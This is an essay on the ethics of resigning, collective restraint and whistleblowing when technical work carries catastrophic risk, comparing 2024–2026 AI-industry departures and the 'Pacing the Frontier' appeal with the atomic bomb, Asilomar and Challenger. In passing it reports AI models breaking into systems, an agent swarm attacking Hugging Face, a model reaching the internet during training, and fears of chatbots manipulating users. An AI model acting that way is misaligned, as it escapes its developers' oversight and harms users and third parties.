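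Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in the spring of 2024 because they had lost confidence in it. Leike had co-led its team on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. He said that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Within weeks he joined Anthropic, which also builds frontier AI, so he was rejecting OpenAI's priorities rather than the work itself. Kokotajlo doubted that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign an exit agreement that barred him from criticizing the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI dropped the terms and he kept the shares. He later founded the AI Futures Project.

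Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He did not say exactly why he was leaving (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). He wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and he listed AI among several connected crises. His letter is weak evidence about extinction risk or Anthropic's conduct. In the same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over a present rather than long-run harm, citing its advertising plans and the chance that ChatGPT would manipulate its users.

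Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk of catastrophe. He had spent three years researching model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as careful.

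Days later, two safety researchers announced that they had left Google DeepMind, according to the Free Press Journal. Bilal Chughtai thought that AI was improving faster than researchers were learning to align it with what people want. He called on companies to slow down and planned to help more people work on catastrophic risk. Josh Engels's move was more a choice of where to work on the danger than a protest against DeepMind. He had enjoyed his job there and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, but he went to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, because he thought the stakes were so high. He saw a real but hard-to-quantify chance that AI would cause serious harm within five years, although he did not consider the recent break-ins especially dangerous in themselves.

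Outsiders could check Parnas's argument because it depended on how software works. Much of Coxon's case was about what people inside two companies believed, which is harder to verify, so what two of his colleagues then wrote carried weight. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right that staff believe AI could kill everyone. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system safe and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees worried more, and that researchers had only methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

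Both men stayed at Anthropic. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, which explains the companies' conduct but not his own decision to stay. Since both lead safety research, either could reasonably argue that he does more to reduce the danger from inside. They also did not endorse everything Coxon said. A person can believe that the technology might kill everyone without thinking that Anthropic is irresponsible to build it.

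### What the departures changed

Parnas's resignation drew a great deal of attention to his argument. *Science* reported that July that it had "brought to light a controversy" among computer scientists (quoted in a draft at SAILDART). The resignation also helped prompt the debate at MIT. In 1987 Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group formed over the danger of nuclear war, gave him an award named after Norbert Wiener. But the government did not abandon missile defence, and by 2001 it had spent about $100 billion on it, according to an estimate Bowyer cites. Congress cut the SDI budget in the mid-1980s, but the cuts had started before Parnas resigned.

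The effects of the 2026 resignations are even harder to isolate. By the time Coxon left, OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken steps to pause some training while they investigated their models' break-ins, partly in response to a July petition from their own and other companies' staff. OpenAI had also begun training a much more powerful model on August 28. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his essay calling for a slowdown around the time of the resignations. All this happened within a few months, and a resignation may have mattered mostly by adding to existing pressure.

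The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because almost all of them involve people who chose to speak and whom reporters noticed. A count of moral departures from Los Alamos in 1945 would have found none, since the official story was that Rotblat had gone home to be nearer his wife. Engels had been gone for three weeks before he announced it. Richard Ruquist, once an enthusiast for missile defence, gave up a good job at a major SDI contractor in February 1987 after his own analyses turned him against it. He described this in *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars* (1988). He arguably sacrificed more than Parnas, who gave up a part-time consultancy, but he is much less well known. People who turn down a job offer because of the danger usually leave no public record.

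The successes of people who stay are even harder to count. Parnas mentioned one of his own in the 1987 interview. In 1971 the Navy asked him to review a new computer, and he found the design "incredibly inept". He worked with scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory, became a part-time employee there, and over several years helped persuade senior officers that the project was a waste of money. Few people have heard of this, although it probably had a more direct result than his famous resignation.

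Famous resignations give an inflated idea of how much attention an ordinary one would get. They also can't show whether leaving works more often than staying, because nobody knows how many people left or stayed for moral reasons, or how many dangers those who stayed prevented.

### Leaving or staying

An engineer who leaves gives up whatever influence she had, which may be a lot or almost none. Parnas could win the argument about the Navy computer from inside because the officers were eventually willing to listen and could cancel the project. He thought no advice could rescue SDI. Leike had far more authority than most engineers and still could not get the computing power he wanted. An engineer can therefore judge her influence better by whether managers have ever changed a decision because of something she told them than by her seniority.

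Leaving usually attracts more attention than staying, but Hubinger and Marks attracted some while keeping their jobs. Whether others can do the same depends on their employers. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, found that managers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto neither supported nor threatened staff who campaigned against military computing in the 1980s, whereas people on defence contracts risked losing their security clearances. The consequences can also be milder than people fear. Parnas expected to lose all his military contracts when he spoke out, but he kept them. Coxon and his colleagues were more persuasive together than any of them would have been alone, because he could criticize the company freely and they could confirm part of his account from inside it.

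People who leave take their knowledge with them, which helps only if they go somewhere they can use it. Engels left DeepMind for METR, planning to study how models become misaligned during training and to test whether existing safeguards are adequate. That work could be useful to several companies, though an outside evaluator sees only what the companies choose to share. DeepMind also lost a safety researcher. If careful people keep leaving a dangerous project, those who remain will be less careful on average.

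The engineer should probably stay for now if her managers are investigating the danger and she has some say in how they do it. But she should decide in advance what would make her leave, such as a release before anyone has tested for the fault she fears. The scientists at Los Alamos who meant to raise their doubts after the test were waiting until it was nearly too late. She should also refuse to assure anyone that the system is safe if she doesn't believe it is. She can refuse without resigning, but if her employer insists, she has the same reason to leave that Parnas had.

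## Collective restraint and appeals to government

An engineer who resigns over a danger usually faces the consequences alone, and a company that slows down alone is in much the same position. If it spends three extra months on safety, its rivals can take its customers and release something just as dangerous in the meantime. No company falls behind if they all take the extra three months.

How hard collective restraint is depends on what the members want. In an invented example with two companies, each scores 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4, because it gets the whole market, and the other scores 0. Racing therefore scores one point more than holding back, whatever the rival does, so neither company can rely on the other's promise to hold back unless someone imposes a penalty of more than one point for racing. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma,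 and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the name to AI companies.

But the companies may instead be in the position Parfit described, where both do best by holding back together. Suppose that racing against a cautious rival scores only 2. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then:

Score for holding back = 3p

Score for racing = 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

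A company does better by holding back whenever p, the probability that its rivals will also hold back, is more than one half, so the companies need reassurance about each other rather than a penalty. They need more reassurance as their number grows. If a company has four rivals and restraint works only when all of them hold back, it has to be about 84% sure of each one, because 0.84 to the fourth power is about one half.

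Appeals to colleagues mostly offer reassurance, while appeals to governments ask for a penalty. Scientists and engineers have tried both.

### The atomic scientists in 1945

In 1939 Leo Szilard asked physicists in the United States and France not to publish results on chain reactions, because German scientists would read them. This early attempt at restraint failed because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway, and the Americans then published too.

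By June 1945 the decision about how to use the atomic bomb belonged to the US government. Seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck and including Szilard, wrote a report for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. They called themselves "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which other people were unaware. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before observers from many countries, instead of using it on Japan without warning. They argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust that an international agreement would need. They also thought an agreement would be useless without controls, such as tracking every pound of uranium mined.

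Four senior scientists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, replied within days that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. They added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. Florman later made a similar argument about engineers.

In July Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, where General Groves held it until August 1. Truman almost certainly never saw it, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6. Opinion in the Chicago laboratory was less clear than the petition suggests. In a poll of 150 scientists there, 46% chose "a military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender. "A military demonstration"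 could describe bombing either an empty island or a city.

The signers could not withhold anything, since the bombs were nearly ready and belonged to the army, and secrecy stopped them from telling the public. Once they could speak openly, they helped defeat a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian commission instead. They did not get international control. Franck's group had predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

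### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying toxin genes, new resistance to antibiotics or DNA from tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, to write guidelines. Unlike Franck's group, they asked for restraint from the people who controlled the work, and nobody is known to have broken the pause.

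About 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would stay off limits. In 1976 NIH made a version of these precautions mandatory for everyone it funded. A biologist who broke the rules could now lose a grant.

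Checking compliance was fairly easy because biologists gain little from a result they can't publish. It became harder when the rewards grew. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing a Harvard group to clone the rat gene for insulin, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and repeated the work with approved material, but the public learned of the breach only months later. The NIH rules did not bind private companies, although most said they would comply.

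Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and to lift it. The organizers had also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that Asilomar let researchers define the risk narrowly, as a matter of laboratory safety, and so settle which questions the public could ask. The narrow agenda probably helped the meeting agree in under four days, but the experience of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggests that the public could have taken part. The city council halted some of the research in 1976 and appointed a panel of residents, who studied it for months and then let it go ahead with extra safeguards.

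### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked in *Science* that nobody create mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can take a left-handed or right-handed form, but life uses only one of each pair, such as the left-handed amino acids in natural proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognize invaders largely by molecular shape, so they might not detect it, and the viruses that control ordinary bacteria could not infect it. The scientists feared that it could spread without limit and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

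Some scientists who had been working towards mirror cells, including the biologist Kate Adamala, gave up that goal. They and their colleagues asked other researchers to do the same unless compelling evidence showed that mirror life would be safe, and they asked funders not to pay for it. The group thought that making a mirror cell was at least a decade away. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

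Scientists continued the discussion at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, where they had more trouble deciding how to handle the steps that lead to a mirror cell. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, would make mirror medicines easier to produce but would also be a step toward a mirror bacterium. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* that year that a mirror organism was a distant prospect and that fear of one should not stop research on mirror-image molecules.

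This appeal is the best counterexample to the argument that it is too early to act on distant dangers. The scientists acted before anyone's product, company or career depended on mirror bacteria, so restraint required few people to give up much. Acting this early also means that the appeal has not yet had a hard test, since nobody could have made a mirror bacterium in 2025.

### The wording of "Pacing the Frontier"

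On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control it. They added that each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" down.

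The AI employees who signed the open letter asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that were "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Many headlines did not make this clear, including ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), but *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) said plainly that it was not a call to stop. The difference matters because someone could sign while thinking the current pace was fine. Dean Ball of OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for it.

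The petition had 1,134 signers on its first day. The programmer akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the list that evening and counted 267 anonymous signers. The total reached 1,273 two days later, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), and the software developer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 in early August. These totals are large for an industry petition but a small share of the workforce. thezvi reproduces early estimates, based on LinkedIn employee counts, that 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed.

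The more striking signatories were senior figures, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition as companies, though OpenAI wrote only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

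Those who did not sign took different positions. AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry might have to slow down but wanted a method that did not feel like collusion or regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Google told Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, only that it was committed to developing AI safely. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote the same day that preaching AI doom and centralizing control was itself more dangerous, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), although his chief scientist had signed. Elon Musk's AI company was missing from the list.

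John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed the petition because he thought it would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. He wanted them to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved. On September 3, lawmakers behind AI safety laws in three states made a similar request in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called on the companies to negotiate a joint limit on their pace immediately and to let third parties verify it.

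### Amodei's essay and the reaction

Nine days later, Amodei (2026) went further than the petition, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He argued that researchers could learn much more from current models, so an extra year or two would be useful.

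Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for other companies, but Amodei thought the other two needed cooperation from the industry or governments.

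Altman also promised to admit evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia dismissed the risks as overblown.

President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins". WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings and later wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to Hsiao's *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026), Chinese state media called the proposal an American containment strategy, and European governments ruled out halting AI. Yet Trump's administration had already shown it could hold companies back. Earlier in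 2026, AFP noted, it blocked the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on national security grounds, and both companies complied until it reversed the orders.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending they needed permission. He had a point, because a chief executive has choices that an ordinary signer lacks. But the law treats slowing down together differently from slowing down alone. On September 18 four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that they had agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs cited the July petition as early evidence of coordination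 but did not object to any company slowing down by itself. Amodei had foreseen this difficulty and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least make them possible.

### What the companies have done since

On September 29 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company, along with OpenAI's president, signed an accord with Trump at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for all of it. None of these measures limits how fast anyone may develop AI. The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended but did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive.

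Two companies also slowed down unilaterally. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after one of them reached the internet during training on September 20. It later admitted that the pause had hurt it competitively, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had prompted it to. It is moving more than a hundred staff to safety and security work but has continued smaller research runs, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

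Amodei announced that delay on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would limit how quickly companies could use one model to build the next, perhaps by making them wait 60 to 90 days. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which would rise as safeguards improved. Infobae noted that they didn't specify a number, a deadline or who would judge compliance. That Thursday, Brockman reportedly told staff that revenue was now the company's "north star".

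Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement. Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a December 3 meeting with the White House, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027.

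### Whether restraint favours the leaders

Sacks called Amodei's proposed law regulatory capture, because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot. For example, if complying cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.02% of OpenAI's revenue, which Infobae puts at about $50 billion a year, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but that would also exempt some dangerous models, since people can download and alter many of the smaller models.

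Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that an unregulated race is dangerous but does not want the company that is winning it to set the pace, since a freeze favors whoever is ahead when it starts. The blogger thezvi doubts the strategy of leading in order to set an example of safety, arguing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it also pushes rivals to build faster.

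Trump's complaint was nearly the opposite of Sacks's. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reported that he asked when industry leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The same rules can't both entrench the leading companies and ruin them. The companies' self-interest is a good reason to have someone else write the rules, but it does not show that the rules are unnecessary. Berg and his colleagues also had interests, and their self-imposed pause probably helped them avoid stricter laws.

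### What the comparison can predict

| Appeal | Who had to hold back | Commercial stakes | Ease of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report and Szilard's petition, 1945 | One government | None | Very hard, because of secrecy | Ignored; civilian control of atomic energy a year later |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A modest number of laboratories, mostly with public funding | Small at first | Fairly easy, through publications and grants | Pause held; binding rules for funded research |
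| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | A few laboratories and their funders | Small | Fairly easy so far | Wide support; dispute over the steps before a mirror cell |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | At least six American companies, and Chinese ones | Enormous | Hard without access to the companies | Voluntary accord and two short delays; no law |

The two appeals that scientists largely heeded had few participants with little money at stake, though four cases cannot establish a rule, and people remember Asilomar partly because it worked. Berg came to think these conditions were essential, and warned in *Nature* in 2008 that such agreements should be made before corporate scientists dominate a field. AI is well past that point. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November.

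The 1945 case shows that having few actors is not enough to secure restraint. Only one government had to be persuaded, and it had no customers to lose. But it expected to gain from going ahead, and the people appealing to it had no power to delay the work themselves. Ordinary signers of the 2026 petition are in a similar position, facing a president who also thinks he is winning a race. Their chief executives have more power because they can delay their own companies' models.

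The comparison therefore suggests that AI companies will accept audits, evaluators and delays of a few weeks, but that a voluntary agreement to slow down for a year would probably break down. A longer slowdown would need a government that could punish defectors, as NIH could by withholding grants, and some way to check work inside the companies. The December and January deadlines will be an early test of the first part of this prediction. If the companies miss those deadlines, there is little reason to expect them to keep a more demanding promise.

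The engineer with the one-in-a-hundred worry can sign such a petition to let colleagues who share it know that they are not alone, which a memo to her manager can't do. If she believes her company would slow down if its rivals did, she has a good reason to sign. But she still has to write the memo, because her manager won't learn from a petition about the whole industry that she suspects a fault in their own system.

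## Warning outsiders and the law that protects it

If the engineer's manager ignores her memo, she can go over his head. If that fails too, she has to decide whether to tell somebody outside the company. Engineering codes usually cover reporting to the regulator but nothing beyond that. Schwartz (2017), in *Engineering Society Codes of Ethics*, explains that an engineer who reports a danger to the "appropriate authorities" has generally met her obligation even if they do nothing, although the codes rarely make clear which authorities those are. Going to the press is more controversial. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) observes that people tend to see someone who does it as either a traitor or a hero.

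### Preventing harm or avoiding complicity

The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known test in an article about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could burst and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. As Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces it, an engineer may go public about a product's safety if she meets three conditions:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
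2. She has told her superiors.
3. They have not satisfied her, and she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

She has an obligation to go public only if she meets two more:

4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company is wrong.
5. She has strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

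The first three conditions make sense if employees owe their employers some loyalty that only a serious harm can outweigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* notes that some philosophers deny that employees owe this loyalty, because they see employment as simply an exchange of money for labour. The last two conditions protect the whistleblower from a large sacrifice that would probably achieve nothing. The sacrifice can be very large. After Tyler Shultz reported the blood-testing company Theranos to a regulator, the company's lawyers pursued him and his family, costing the family hundreds of thousands of dollars.

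Michael Davis, who bases professional duties on fair play, thinks De George's test fits whistleblowing poorly, for three reasons. Whistleblowers usually suffer badly for speaking out, so a duty to help when helping is easy is an odd model for theirs. Many of them reveal lies or fraud that will not physically hurt anyone. And they seldom prevent the harm, so the fifth condition would excuse nearly all of them. This last objection is weaker than it looks, because De George requires evidence of success only for an obligation to go public, and still permits people to do so when they expect to fail.

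On Davis's own account, people blow the whistle to avoid complicity. An employee must reveal what she has learned through her work if she believes that her organization is doing something seriously wrong and that her work "will contribute" to the wrong unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be true and well grounded, but she does not need evidence that speaking will work.

### Boisjoly and the *Challenger* launch

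Roger Boisjoly was the Morton Thiokol engineer who knew most about the seals in the space shuttle's boosters. In July 1985 he warned Robert Lund in a memo that the company could lose a shuttle and its crew if it did not make the seals a priority. The evening before *Challenger*'s launch in January 1986, he argued against launching in a teleconference that involved 34 people at three sites, according to TU Delft's *the challenger launch decision*. The engineers did not want to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch, and the forecast was far colder. Chapman University's *The Whistle Blowers* (2013) treats his warning as tragically ineffective whistleblowing, although he had warned only his own company and its client.

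De George's test does not require Boisjoly to have called a newspaper that night, even though the danger was specific, documented and hours away. He had no strong evidence that a call would stop the launch. His documents were good but not conclusive, because a seal had also been damaged on a warm day, and NASA's managers used this against him. Read strictly, the test did not even permit him to call, since he had not gone to the board, as the third condition requires. That result is hard to accept, and the condition surely should not apply when there is no time to meet it.

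On Davis's account, whether Boisjoly had a duty to go public the night before the launch depends instead on whether the company was doing wrong. His work was going into the rocket, so he would contribute to any such wrong. He had that duty if his managers were knowingly risking the lives of astronauts who had not been told about the seals, even if no one would have listened, but not if they were making a bad decision in good faith.

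Davis was more interested in what Boisjoly did after the disaster. In February 1986, Boisjoly told the presidential commission investigating it about the warnings and gave it his memos. His testimony came too late to save the astronauts, but Davis thinks he had to testify because his silence would have helped to put a false account on the record. Davis objects to calling a false record a harm because "harm" would then mean little more than "wrong". A better reply for De George is that an honest investigation protects later crews, and NASA did redesign the boosters' joints before the shuttle flew again.

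### When the evidence is a forecast

The engineer worried about a one-in-a-hundred risk has more time than Boisjoly had. She can go to her manager, then his manager and eventually the board, keeping a written record at each step. ASME's *Inspiring Others to Ethical Action* advises engineers to document a problem before they report it outside their organization, and warns that whistleblowing can damage working relationships.

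De George's other conditions are harder for her to meet. A one per cent chance of killing a million people should meet the first on any sensible reading, although it concerns serious harm that a product "will" do and she thinks her system will probably do none. But she has no documents that would convince an impartial observer that her forecast is right, and no strong evidence that publicity would prevent the catastrophe. So under De George's test she may go public once she has tried everything inside the company, but she does not have to.

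The fourth condition suits a defective car much better than her case, because engineers can crash a Pinto and photograph the fire, but they can't run a test that shows a one per cent chance of catastrophe in twenty years. By the time convincing evidence exists, it may be too late to act on it. The condition makes more sense for her if it applies to claims that an impartial observer could check today. She cannot prove that the catastrophe is coming, but she may be able to prove that the system has a particular weakness, that nobody has tested for it, and that her manager refused to pay for a test.

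The fifth condition has a better purpose, since an engineer should not have to ruin her life for nothing. But the evidence of success it requires should depend on how much she risks and how bad the harm would be. Suppose that a confidential report to a regulator has only a one in a thousand chance of averting the catastrophe. It would still prevent ten deaths in expectation, which makes a strong case for an obligation if the report takes her a weekend and does not endanger her job. The case is much weaker if the report would end her career. Good legal protection can therefore turn an optional warning into one she ought to give.

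Davis's account focuses on what her employer is doing now, which she can know much better than the future. She probably has a duty to expose managers who refuse to investigate the danger or who mislead the public about it, but not managers who are studying it honestly. One drawback is that the duty applies only to people who contribute. If she learned of the same danger in another team's project, she would have no duty to report it under Davis's account, while De George's would apply to her exactly as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Davis's account covers only current insiders, so it implies that well-known figures such as Edward Snowden were not whistleblowers.

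### "A Right to Warn"

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed by name. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

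The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" argued that AI companies knew a lot about the dangers of their systems but had only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. Employees could provide this information, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from complaining to anyone except the companies themselves. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because they focus on illegal acts, and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". In 2024, someone who thought an AI model might learn to evade its makers' control usually had no rule to cite, unlike an inspector who reports a missing fire exit and can cite the building code.

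They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

- The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away pay that people have already earned.
- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
- It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
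- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first request reflected one signer's experience. Kokotajlo had risked shares worth nearly $2 million by refusing OpenAI's exit agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

The fourth request is the most contentious, because details of a weak safeguard could help an attacker or a rival. The signers accepted that employees should try an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed. De George also puts internal channels first, but he expects employees to exhaust them even if they are poor. The Decoder reported that OpenAI already had an anonymous integrity hotline and had just formed a safety committee whose members included its chief executive, Sam Altman. An employee worried about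 Altman's decisions would have had good reason to want another place to report them.

### Who may report what, and to whom

Since 2024, legislators have responded to part of this complaint. California and the European Union have protections in force, and the US Congress is considering a bill.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, certain colleagues | Contractors, most other staff, disclosure to the press, smaller harms |
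| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Breaches of any law, including SB 53 | Government agencies, superiors, certain colleagues | Contractors, dangers that break no law |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants, and relatives or colleagues at risk of retaliation | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, authorities and, under some conditions, the public | Dangers that breach no rule, most work before release |
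| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not yet law | Current and former employees, contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal agencies, Congress, superiors | Disclosure to the press |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) treats a risk as catastrophic only if it is "foreseeable and material" and involves more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The harm must also come from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. A million deaths would exceed the threshold, but no court has decided whether a one per cent chance is "material".

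The engineer's larger problem is that she may not qualify as a "covered employee". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed this group. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, finds the definition unclear and suggests that it might cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risk. An engineer who writes one component of a large system would probably fall outside the narrower reading. Leaving her out would be strange, because the people who build a component are often best placed to notice its faults. She could pass her concern to a colleague on the safety team, who could report it with protection.

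An engineer has more protection if her employer has broken a rule. SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, and forbids them from making materially false statements about those risks. Any employee may report a breach to the government under California's general whistleblower law. So if she knows that her company's published risk assessment is false, she can report the false statement much more safely than the risk itself.

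Covered employees who suffer retaliation can sue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Once an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule helps employees because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company attributed the dismissal to sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders can hardly tell which account is right. State fines are a weak deterrent. LawAI puts them at up to $10,000 per violation, for companies that may earn more than $500 million a year.

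Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, give them monthly updates, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter. LawAI warns that a company could often identify who wrote a report, particularly if few people can use the channel, and that the law does not forbid it from trying.

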